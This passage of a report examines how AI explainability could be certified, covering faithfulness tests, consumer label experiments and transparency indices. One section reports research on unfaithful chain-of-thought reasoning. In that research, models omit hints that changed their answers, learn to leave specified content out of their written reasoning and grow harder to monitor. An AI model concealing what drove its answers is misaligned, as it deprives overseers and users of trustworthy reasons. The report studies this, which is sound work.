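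Explanations of opaque models are also hard to check because applicants' characteristics are often correlated. Older applicants usually have longer credit histories, so a formula based on age and another based on credit history might match the network's scores equally well for every applicant the bank has ever had. The first would give the explanation "too young" and the second "short credit history". An assessor could test which formula is closer to the network by inventing a 60-year-old who opened a first account last year. But the training data may have included hardly anyone like that, so the network's score for that person may reveal little about how it scores ordinary applicants.

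The choice of method matters too. The 24 survey respondents who used feature attribution named 16 different techniques. Of all 34 respondents, 18 said they chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and only 10 cited rigorous research. A labeling scheme would probably do better to leave the method to the vendor and test the printed reasons.

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that, logically, any explanation of a model that remains opaque must be unfaithful, or nobody can know whether it is faithful. If a simple substitute reproduced the model perfectly, people could use it to understand the model, which would then no longer be opaque. This argument works against explanations meant to reproduce the whole model, but most printed reasons cover much less. The assessor who changed the postcode found out whether "Your postcode lowered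 your score by 15 points" was true without a complete account of the network.

### Explaining a network that has learned nothing

Some explanations look convincing whatever model they describe. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, developed a test for detecting them. A saliency map is a heat map laid over a picture to show which parts most influenced a network's answer. The researchers took networks trained to recognise images, replaced the learned numbers inside them with random ones, layer by layer, until none were left, and produced new maps. If a map reflects what a network has learned, it should change a great deal when those numbers are replaced.

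Maps from some methods, including Grad-CAM, did change, but those from others, notably guided backpropagation, stayed much the same. The unchanged maps traced the outlines of objects, much as a simple edge detector would, and people had found them convincing because a person would look at the outlines too. In a second check, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels, so that they could only memorise wrong answers, and again some methods produced similar maps.

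The bank could do the same with its loan software. If the software still prints "short credit history" for the same applicants after the bank scrambles the network, the phrase cannot depend on anything the network learned. Passing the test proves much less than failing it, because an explanation can change with the model and still be wrong about it. Yona and Greenfeld argued in 2021 that the original results depended partly on the images chosen, so a certifier should run the test on the kind of data the bank uses.

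Researchers have since tested sparse autoencoders against random baselines. As a network processes text, it represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, and a single number rarely corresponds to a single idea. A sparse autoencoder is a second model that learns to rebuild each list from a few entries in a very large dictionary. Researchers name each entry, for example "legal terminology", by looking at which texts activate it. If the names are right, an assessor might one day see which concepts were active when a model refused a loan.

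In 2025, Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on networks whose internal numbers were set at random rather than learned from text. They used an automated method to score how easily the autoencoders' entries could be interpreted, and the scores were similar to those for trained networks. One possible reason is that even a random network passes along patterns in the text it is given, so an entry can have a clear name without reflecting anything the network has learned.

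Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did roughly the reverse, keeping the trained network and making part of the autoencoder random. In one version, they fixed the dictionary entries at random values and trained the rest of the autoencoder. They tested two fairly small language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B.

| Measure (higher is better) | Fully trained autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
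|---|---|---|
| Reproducing the network's activity | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of the entries | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Matching single entries to known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing the network's output in a targeted way | 0.72 | 0.73 |

They also made artificial data from 3,200 known features, so that they could count how many each autoencoder found. In the more realistic of two versions, each of the four designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. Three of the designs found only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all among the most common, while the fourth found 43%.

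The baselines were only partly random. Some part of the autoencoder still learned from the network in all of them, and one let dictionary entries move a limited distance from their random starting points. The results show that a high score is poor evidence that a trained autoencoder has found something real, though they do not rule out that it has. If a certifier set the pass mark for interpretability at 0.85, both the trained and the partly random versions would get the label, so the check would not deter anyone.

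### Whether a model's written reasoning reports what moved it

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. A buyer might take this text for a record of how the model reached its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, an AI company, tested whether this is so in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025).

"Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think", a 2025 Anthropic paper, describes an experiment in which models answered multiple-choice questions twice, once as normal and once with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, 39% of the time. Both acknowledged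 hints less often on harder questions. Reasoning that left out the hint was also longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so buyers cannot assume that a detailed explanation is honest.

This experiment applies the postcode test to written reasoning. An assessor could change an applicant's postcode and, if the decision flips, check whether the reasoning mentions the postcode. Loan software that did as badly as Claude 3.7 Sonnet would leave it out three times in four. Both models are now old, and they were tested with quiz hints rather than facts in a loan file, so nobody should apply these rates to a current product, and a certifier would have to measure each product separately.

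A product could get a perfect score on this test by mentioning every fact in the file. The test therefore has to include facts that made no difference and count how often the reasoning wrongly cites them as reasons. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses a measure that accounts for such errors. A monitor, usually another AI model, reads the reasoning and judges whether something influenced the answer. The score is the monitor's true positive rate multiplied by its true negative rate. A monitor that always judges that the postcode mattered scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that tosses a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

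In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the test data and the scoring code (*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, 2026). A certifier could build on them, but a label would need more than a single score, because two checks with the same score can differ in usefulness. A check that catches 70% of unfaithful explanations and wrongly flags 40% of faithful ones scores 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. In the earlier example of a label worth €100,000, no fine could make that check work. A check that catches 42% and never flags a faithful explanation also scores 0.42, but it would work well with a large enough fine. A label should therefore publish both rates. It should also name the monitor, because the result depends on the monitor as well as the model (*Learning to Be Monitored*, 2026).

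### How much reasoning remains visible

Tests of written reasoning are most useful when models need to write their reasoning down. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and colleagues, examines how far that need is shrinking by measuring how well models solve problems without writing anything down. It also measures how well models can control what they write. Models that start out better at predicting text also reason better without writing, as do some newer designs. Later stages of training can increase models' control over what they write. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but expect written reasoning to become less informative as models grow more intelligent.

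The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body that tests models before release, reached a similar conclusion in December. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

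The exact figure is uncertain. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, which used a wider set of tasks, put it at probably 15 to 40 minutes and gave the institute's own estimate as 30. Even 15 minutes is a large jump, since the same forecasters, using data up to April 2026, had expected models to pass seven minutes by 2028.

Models have also gained some control over what they write in their reasoning. In March 2026 OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* described the lack of control as reassuring, since a model that cannot shape its reasoning is less able to hide anything in it. By December the institute had found that newer models were better at leaving out specified content when told to, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网 notes that the institute tested models under explicit instructions and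 gave no figures for how often models leave out content in ordinary use.

The trend hardly matters for most loan decisions, because the software never needed written reasoning to make them. Weighing twenty facts about an applicant is probably much easier for a current model than solving a 40-minute maths problem. A model that can reach the decision without writing anything may come up with its paragraph of reasons only afterwards.

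*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) tested four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families and found that written reasoning can be unreliable even when a model could not reach its answer without it, a case in which some researchers had hoped it would be reliable. A certifier therefore could not solve the problem by restricting the label to tasks hard enough to require written reasoning.

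Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method for training models to put more information about their eventual answer into their reasoning. The method restored much of the lost monitorability in models that the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor, and it also made ordinary models easier to monitor. A label could give vendors a reason to pay for such training, if buyers cared enough about it.

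### Simple models, useful clues and a look inside

Babic and Cohen would rather give up post hoc explanations where law or morality requires real reasons. They object that several explanations can fit one decision, that none of them need be the actual reason, and that all of them come after the fact. A lender who refuses a loan and later invents a respectable reason has not told the applicant why, and Babic and Cohen call explanation algorithms "insincere-by-design" for doing much the same. They prefer interpretable models, such as weighted sums and small decision trees. They admit that these are sometimes less accurate, and think people should face that tradeoff openly.

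For loans, using an interpretable model may sacrifice little accuracy. In 2019, Rudin and Radin described a team that entered a competition to explain opaque models of home-loan risk. The team found that an interpretable model predicted defaults about as well as the opaque models and submitted it instead. One dataset is not conclusive, but vendors of opaque credit models should at least have to show that a scorecard would do worse. Software that reads photographs or long documents is different, because nobody knows how to build an interpretable model that does the work of a large language model.

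Engineers have a good reason to keep using post hoc methods anyway. In the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using pictures in which the wolves stood in snow. They showed its answers to 27 students who had taken a machine-learning course. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 12 of the students suspected that the classifier was relying on snow, and afterward 25 did.

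An explanation used this way only has to suggest something to check. If it points to the snow, the engineer can paste a husky onto a snowy background and see whether the model's answer changes. If the explanation was wrong, the engineer has lost an afternoon. The applicant who reads "short credit history" can't run such a test, and may spend a year building up a credit history for nothing.

The survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues fits this division. Of the 34 respondents, 26 said that explanation methods had helped their project moderately or significantly, and 18 had used them for debugging. But 15 said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and eight had either not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. The sample is small and respondents were rating their own projects, but they had direct experience of these methods, and a bank manager is unlikely to be better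 at spotting a bad explanation. Only three respondents listed compliance with regulations as a goal, so the survey contains little evidence about the use a label would encourage.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study the insides of networks, have better evidence than names for dictionary entries. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answered particular questions, then interfered with the steps they had found. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced those features with ones for California, it answered "Sacramento". They would have been unlikely to predict this result from a wrong account of the mechanism.

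They also looked at how the model added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as children learn at school. The explanation was clear and correct as arithmetic, but it did not describe what the network had done.

Researchers can sometimes catch an unfaithful explanation by examining the model's internals, but they cannot yet do so reliably. Lindsey and colleagues said their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only part of the mechanism. A certifier cannot use a method that succeeds this rarely, although a regulator investigating a single suspicious model might find it valuable.

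### What a label could promise

A certifier could write a testable standard today by replacing the words "explainable" and "interpretable" with narrower claims. The pass marks below are examples, and a certifier would have to set its own for each use.

| Claim on the label | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable: a person can work out the score | Bank clerks who have only the published rules recalculate 100 randomly chosen scores, with ten minutes for each | At least 99 exact matches |
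| The printed reasons include every input that cost the applicant 10 points or more | An assessor replaces inputs, singly and in pairs, in 3,000 randomly chosen refusals | An omission in no more than 20 refusals |
| The printed reasons made a difference | The assessor replaces the facts named in the same 3,000 explanations | The score rises by at least 10 points in 2,980 cases |
| The reasons depend on what the model learned | The assessor scrambles the network and prints the reasons again | They match the originals no more often than reasons shuffled among applicants would |
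| Written reasoning discloses what changed the answer | The assessor changes some facts that alter the decision and others that do not | The reasoning blames at least 95% of the facts that mattered and at most 5% of those that did not |

The clerks have a time limit because a 4,000-line rulebook could produce exact matches even if nobody could follow it. For the tests that replace inputs, the certifier must also specify the replacement values, such as those of a typical approved applicant. Otherwise an assessor could reverse almost any refusal by giving the applicant an income of a million euros.

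A certifier needs a large sample to reliably tell acceptable products from unacceptable ones. Suppose buyers would accept a product that omits an important reason in one refusal in 200, but not one that does so in one in 100. Testing 300 refusals and allowing no omissions would fail the unacceptable product 95% of the time, but it would also fail the acceptable one 78% of the time, and honest vendors would stop applying. Testing 3,000 refusals and allowing 20 omissions would fail the unacceptable product about 96% of the time and the acceptable one only about 8%. The extra runs cost little because a computer does them.

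TRUSTED AI's assessors already set performance limits and test software on independent samples, so they could count a reason omitted from an explanation as another kind of error. In any scheme, the assessor should first try the tests on software whose real reasons are known, then rerun them on the product whenever the vendor updates the model.

Current tests could not support several claims that vendors might want to put on a label. An assessor could not confirm "this is the complete reason for the decision" for a large neural network, because they can try only some combinations of facts. Nor could they confirm "the model takes no account of where you live", since facts that nobody thought to check may reveal the neighbourhood. An assessor could report that the model's written reasoning passed a particular test, but not that it is a record of how the model decided. A high interpretability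 score would not justify the claim "we understand how our model works", because a partly random autoencoder can score nearly as high.

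## Experiments on how people respond to labels and explanations

A vendor that pays an assessor to rerun 3,000 refusals has higher costs than one that just prints "explainable" on the brochure, and it recovers the extra cost only if buyers prefer the tested product. Most experiments on AI labels have used invented products with no actual software, so participants who rated a labelled product higher were responding to the label alone.

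### Labels on imaginary products

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 302 Swiss adults, representative of the population by age and gender. Each participant chose one low-stakes use of AI, such as recommending music, and one high-stakes use (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval). They read a short description of each system and rated their trust in it from 0 to 100. They then learned about an existing Swiss certificate, the Digital Trust Label, and rated the same systems again as if both had earned it.

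Trust rose from 49.4 to 58.5 for the high-stakes uses and from 66.7 to 73.3 for the low-stakes ones. Willingness to use the systems rose by 8.4 and 4.6 points, respectively. No control group rated the systems twice without a label, so some of the increase may come from participants guessing what the researchers expected.

Only 55% of participants thought the label addressed their concerns about AI, yet 81% said they would prefer a system that had it. In separate interviews with 12 people, 11 said the label's security criteria covered what they had in mind, but only two said the same about "fair user interaction". A label that says "explainable" seems more likely to have this second problem, with criteria that don't cover what people expect. Some interviewees warned that a label without accuracy figures could lead to blind trust.

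A better design is to show the label to only some participants. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that did this. In the first, 128 people recruited mainly through social media imagined applying for a job at a company that screened applicants with a fictional AI system called MyJob. Half saw a "trustworthy AI" label and a note explaining it. On a seven-point scale, the label raised belief in the system's competence by 0.95 points and intention to use such systems by 1.10 points.

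The second study, with 232 people, added a label that listed the European Union expert group's seven requirements for trustworthy AI. This longer label raised belief in the system's competence by about half a point more than the simple label did. Participants could not check whether MyJob met any of the requirements, so they seem to have treated a longer list of promises as stronger evidence.

The third study had 846 participants, chosen to resemble the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity, and included low-stakes systems. Average intention to use the first system was 4.04 with the label and 3.40 without it. The stakes made no significant difference, contrary to what Scharowski and colleagues had found.

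This study also showed that a label can hurt products that lack one. People who had seen a labelled system rated an unlabelled one 3.92 for competence, compared with 4.21 among people who had seen no label. De Almeida and colleagues had told everyone explicitly that the unlabelled system had no certificate, which a vendor would leave out of a real brochure. But a procurement form with a box for certificates would make the absence just as obvious and push vendors towards the defensive labelling that Harbaugh and colleagues predicted.

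### Colours assigned at random

*The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that people reward the label itself. One hundred people in Germany and Austria looked at invented smart fridges and voice assistants. Some products carried a traffic-light label, which participants understood as showing how well the product met the same seven requirements, but a computer had assigned the colours at random.

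Trust, acceptance and intention to use all rose as the label went from red to yellow to green. When participants compared two labels directly, they were also willing to pay more for the product with the better colour. Advertising slogans had no effect on trust, so participants responded to the label differently than to marketing.

Participants who rated their own AI skills higher on a questionnaire reacted more strongly to the colours, trusting green products more and red ones less. This analysis was exploratory and relied on self-ratings, but it gives no reason to expect that knowledgeable users will recognise an arbitrary label. The participants with higher scores may have understood the requirements better and assumed that somebody had applied them.

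Unlabelled products got about the same ratings as yellow ones. So in a voluntary scheme, a vendor expecting a red label would do better to leave its product unlabelled, since people would rate it as average. A graded label can expose bad products only if the law or a large customer requires every vendor to use it.

### Certificates that changed very little

Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, found almost no effect. They asked 520 people recruited in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and deciding how much to hand to a financial adviser. One group got an AI adviser called FinBot with no information about its quality. A second group got a FinBot with a certificate from TÜV, the well-known German inspection brand. A third got a FinBot that had passed formal verification, a mathematical proof that software behaves as specified for every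 possible input. The fourth group got a certified human adviser.

The group with no information about FinBot's quality invested €51,673 on average, the certificate group €54,454 and the proof group €56,020. Chance could easily have produced these differences. Trust did not differ significantly either. The table shows the trust results alongside the earlier ones. Because the studies used different scales, it gives each change as a share of the scale's full range.

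| Study | What participants learned | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Scharowski and colleagues, high stakes | System has the Digital Trust Label | +9% |
| Scharowski and colleagues, low stakes | System has the Digital Trust Label | +7% |
| De Almeida and colleagues, first study | Simple label | +16% |
| De Almeida and colleagues, second study | Simple label | +34% |
| De Almeida and colleagues, second study | Label listing seven requirements | +44% |
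| De Almeida and colleagues, third study | Label listing seven requirements | +13% |
| Tausch and colleagues | TÜV certificate | −2.5%, not significant |
| Tausch and colleagues | Formal proof | −3%, not significant |

The table's figures for de Almeida and colleagues measure belief in the system's competence. The same simple label on the same fictional system had twice the effect in their second study as in their first, which suggests that neither informal sample gives a reliable estimate of the effect's size. The third study's 13% is the best of the four estimates.

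Differences in wording may explain part of the gap between that figure and the FinBot result. De Almeida and colleagues' participants read that a panel of experts had verified the system, while those who saw the TÜV certificate read that it did not ensure that FinBot functioned correctly. If that statement removed the certificate's effect, vendors will have a strong reason to leave such disclaimers out.

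The issuer may matter too. *In seal we trust* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not raise trust in an AI system, except among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. Participants most wanted seals based on verification, but understood these least. People also cannot always tell whether an issuer exists. Amtivo, a certification company with an interest in the result, put three invented trust marks among ten real ones in a British survey and reported that one in three people were fooled by the invented marks.

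FinBot's certificate and proof changed only participants' confidence that they knew how the adviser worked. On a five-point scale, this averaged 2.95 with no quality information, 3.16 with the certificate and 3.30 with the proof. Only the difference between no information and the proof was clearly significant. Participants had learned that somebody had checked FinBot, but not how it picked investments. A label could therefore make a bank manager feel better informed about loan software without explaining why the software refused any particular loan.

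### What practitioners want from a label

People who work with AI may be harder to impress with labels. For *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people, 15 of whom had practical experience with AI. The interviewees saw prototype labels, modelled on the EU's energy labels, that graded two image-recognition models on properties such as accuracy and power use.

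Most participants liked how quickly they could compare the models. Many wanted an official, independent body to issue the labels but struggled to name one. Nearly half worried that such a body might not be objective. One participant raised the possibility of bribes, and another recalled that people had gamed organic labels.

Opinions on self-certification were mixed. One software developer wanted a central authority so that companies could not make up their own labels. Another thought that open access to the certification method would let anyone check the result. This is a good argument when outsiders can run the product. The head of an AI start-up doubted that he could rely on a label and said he would rather test models himself.

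Some experienced interviewees still misread the labels. One took "robustness", which here meant resistance to deliberately altered images, as a sign that a model rarely made things up. Seeing energy use graded also led interviewees to talk about it more. A label that mentioned explanations might similarly prompt a bank to ask about them, which would be useful even if the grade were poor evidence.

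The participants were 16 volunteers. Five had worked with at least one of the researchers, and none was choosing a product to buy. A large bank can demand test results, put penalties in the contract and send its own specialists. The label alone is probably worth less to that kind of customer than the consumer studies suggest. A small lender without such specialists is more like the people who rated MyJob.

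### Reasons that contain no information

Vendors can also influence buyers with the explanations themselves. The idea that an empty reason might be enough comes from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (1978), in which Langer, Blank and Chanowitz had someone ask to jump the queue for a photocopier. With five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed when given no reason, 94% when told the person was in a rush, and 93% when told "because I have to make copies", which gave no new information. With 20 pages, the empty reason did no better than none (24% each), while 42% agreed when told the person was in a rush.

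Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tried the same thing with software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. Thirty people used a prototype that recommended food. One group got no explanations, one got real explanations and one got explanations with no content. The empty explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones. With roughly ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The photocopier result also suggests that people listen more carefully when a request inconveniences them, so an applicant refused a mortgage might not settle for "your application did not meet our criteria".

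An informative explanation can do more harm than an empty one when the answer is wrong. *Perfection Not Required* (2021) describes earlier experiments in which a good reason for a poor recommendation made people more likely to accept it. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI assistant about as accurate as they were. The assistant improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the assistant's answer whether it was right or wrong.

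Those systems are now old, but the problem persists with language models. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a model's help. Explanations again increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on the incorrect ones when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. So users do respond to the substance of an explanation when it contains something they can check, which a printed reason such as "short credit history" does not.

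Warnings can also change people's opinions of an AI system without much changing their behaviour. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested three labels on a chatbot that agreed too readily with its users. Among 2,610 participants, the two more specific labels lowered trust in the chatbot slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but had little effect on how far its advice swayed people. The ratings in most label studies may therefore not predict what buyers would do.

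Candid disclosure may lose a company customers. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes research in which detailed notices about AI use in news made readers check sources more often but reduced their trust and subscriptions, even though they had asked for the detail. The extra detail on de Almeida and colleagues' label had the opposite effect, perhaps because all of it was reassuring. A vendor that publishes how often its explanations fail could therefore lose sales to one that publishes a list of principles.

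### What shoppers pay for

None of the AI studies recorded real purchases. For *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*, Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira (2015) did so in 26 stores of an American supermarket chain, where they put either a Fair Trade label or a generic placebo label on two popular coffees. Sales were almost 10% higher with the Fair Trade label. When the price also rose by 8% or 9%, sales of the more expensive coffee held steady but sales of the cheaper one fell by about 30%.

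The placebo label let the experiment test more than whether labels increase sales. Shoppers favored a certificate they probably knew over a label that only looked like one, which is encouraging. But the experiment could not show whether they knew what Fair Trade required, or whether they would have noticed if its inspections had stopped.

In *Product labelling in the market for organic food* (2012), Janssen and Hamm asked 2,441 buyers of organic food in six European countries to choose between products with different organic logos and prices. The amount people would pay varied considerably between logos. They would pay most for well-known logos that they trusted and believed to have strict standards and controls, but in many cases they inferred this strictness from familiarity with the logo, not from knowledge of the scheme.

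An established eco-label can become familiar to buyers over decades, and scandals can correct their impressions of it along the way. The AI seals launched in the autumn of 2026 are too new for that. Buyers will probably judge them by the reputation of the organization behind them, such as a university or a company known for inspecting cars, whether or not it is good at testing explanations.

### When trusting a label is sensible

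Relying on a label without checking it can be reasonable. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), participants read game show transcripts and tried to spot lies with the help of an AI adviser. Those given a poor adviser and no information about its quality did worse than they would have alone, partly because they expected too much of AI. Their performance recovered once they were told how effective the adviser really was, and they didn't need to understand how it worked.

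A good certificate could do the same for the bank manager. Suppose half of 100 loan products give faithful explanations, and a certifier passes 45 of the 50 faithful products and five of the 50 unfaithful ones. A manager who picks any labelled product then has a 90% chance of getting a faithful one, compared with 50% without the label. Checking the explanations personally would take far more work and might well give a worse result.

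If the certifier passes 40 of the unfaithful products instead of five, the chance falls to 53%. The manager sees the same seal in both cases. Judging by the random traffic lights, the manager would also respond in much the same way. How much a vendor gains from the label therefore depends, at least at first, on how strict the certifier seems.

Experience can correct that impression if people can see the failures. At the end of the FinBot study, participants learned that their imaginary investment had either gained 10% a year or lost 3% a year. Tausch and colleagues found that this news affected trust much more than the certificate or the proof had. But people seldom find out that an explanation was unfaithful, as they would with a bad loan, so the manager could go on trusting the seal for years.

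## What AI developers disclose and promise when they are free to choose

A bank manager who distrusts seals could check what the companies behind the loan software publish about it. Many vendors build on a large model from a developer such as OpenAI or Google, so the manager might ask that developer what data went into the model. The developer could refuse to answer, give a reply too vague to be wrong, such as "a diverse mix of high-quality sources", or send a precise but false list.

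Surveys of what companies publish are good at identifying refusals and vague answers, which outsiders can recognise, but they can hardly detect false answers, because a false answer looks like a true one until somebody with access to the company checks it.

### A hundred questions for developers

The longest record of this kind is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other American universities have published three times since October 2023. It scores the transparency of companies that develop foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* by Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), covers 13 developers.

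The index consists of 100 yes-or-no questions, or indicators, each worth one point. For each question, the researchers publish a definition, notes on what counts, and an example of an adequate answer. In the 2025 edition, 34 questions cover what went into the model, such as the five largest sources of licensed data or the energy used in training. Another 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover who uses it, for what, and under which rules.

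The average score in Stanford CRFM's Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.7 in 2025. IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest score any company has received, and gave six answers that no other company gave. Elon Musk's xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney shared that year's lowest score, 14. Six of the 13 developers, including Google and OpenAI, earned nothing for basic information about their models, such as size and design, according to the project's web page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the questions it used to test its model. Such overlap can make a model look better than it is.

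The index gives a zero for a missing answer or one that is too vague. It generally doesn't verify specific answers, so a developer could earn a point by inventing an energy figure.

It also measures a different kind of transparency from the one the bank manager needs, because nearly all its questions are about how open the company is. The question most relevant to explaining a decision is whether users can see the text a model writes before it answers, and Anthropic's hint experiments showed how much that text can leave out. A developer could score 95 and still sell a model whose stated reasons don't reflect how it reached its answers.

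### How much of the fall is real

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) announced the 2025 results, and the averages seem to support its title. But the researchers changed three things between 2024 and 2025, each of which lowered the average or could have.

The 2023 and 2024 editions used the same 100 questions. For 2025, the team added topics, merged some of the old questions and required more detail on others, so a company that published exactly the same information in 2024 and 2025 could have lost points.

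The two editions also scored different companies. Four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5, while some of the most open developers of 2024 dropped out of the sample. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell by about six points, from 55 to 49, compared with a fall of 17 in the headline figure.

The 2024 edition scored only the 14 companies that agreed to write a report about themselves. The 2025 edition also scored six companies that did not write one, using public information. Those six averaged 25, while the seven that wrote their own reports averaged 54, only four points below the 2024 average.

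The average score of the nine developers fell because Meta lost 29 points and Mistral, a French developer, lost 37. The other seven gained between one and two points on average. Most of them lost points, but large gains by IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, outweighed those losses. Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, so its score may have fallen partly because it did not supply facts that it would have included in a report. Meta wrote a report in both years, and its score still fell from 60 to 31.

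Six companies appear in all three editions.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Average | 36 | 54 | 43 |

All six developers scored lower in 2025 than in 2024, but four scored higher than in 2023 even though the questions had become harder. The two that were most open in 2023 became the least open.

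Some companies did withdraw information, regardless of which questions they were asked. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published how much computing power and electricity it used to train its model, and how much carbon this emitted. In 2025 it published none of these figures. The 2024 carbon figure had been of little use anyway, because it was a range of "2 – 300" tonnes.

No 2026 edition had appeared by early December 2026, and the scores are dated. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists the models the scores are based on, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. Both companies have since replaced those models several times.

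### Certificates that few companies sought

A company must apply for a voluntary certificate, whereas a scoring team can grade it without its consent. Malta was one of the first countries to offer a certificate for AI systems, but the scheme had no applicants when Cihon and colleagues reviewed it in 2021. The honesty condition predicts that any label buyers ignore will also have no applicants.

ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, has been adopted by more large companies. Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic and IBM all announced certificates between late 2024 and late 2025. In the index published in December 2025, Amazon scored 39, Anthropic 46 and IBM 95. The certificate covers how a company manages its AI work, not how much it publishes, so a buyer who took it as a sign of openness would have learned almost nothing about how open the company was.

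### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven AI companies also made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in 2024.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the wording of these eight commitments to write 30 yes-or-no questions, then looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

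The companies' lowest average score, 17%, was for protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model. Eleven of the 16 companies, including Meta, Nvidia and IBM, scored zero on this measure.

A score of zero is weak evidence that a company broke its promise. It means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence that the company kept it, and a company that protects its model weights well has good reason not to describe how. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. Some signatories hardly develop models, so they had few weights to protect. Wang and colleagues acknowledge these points but argue that companies could disclose more without harming their security or their business.

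The wording makes it even harder to show that a company has broken its commitments. Signatories "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", and it is hard to think of a clear violation short of abolishing those teams. The July version applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company that stayed behind the leaders could sign it without ever building a model it covered.

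The scores also cannot show what the commitments achieved, because nobody scored the companies on the same questions before they signed. Many of these companies were already testing their models and publishing safety reports by then. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, took the top six places, but they are also among the richest companies on the list, with the most staff to write such reports.

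OpenAI's results show how much a company's score depends on who writes the questions. It ranked first of 16 on commitments that the companies had agreed to, but a year later it scored 35 out of 100 on the transparency index, whose questions academics had chosen. IBM scored zero on one of the commitment topics, weight security, but got the highest score in the index's history. All of these scores can be accurate, but a vendor that may choose which one to print on its brochure will choose the better one, as bond issuers do with ratings.

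### The accord of September 2026

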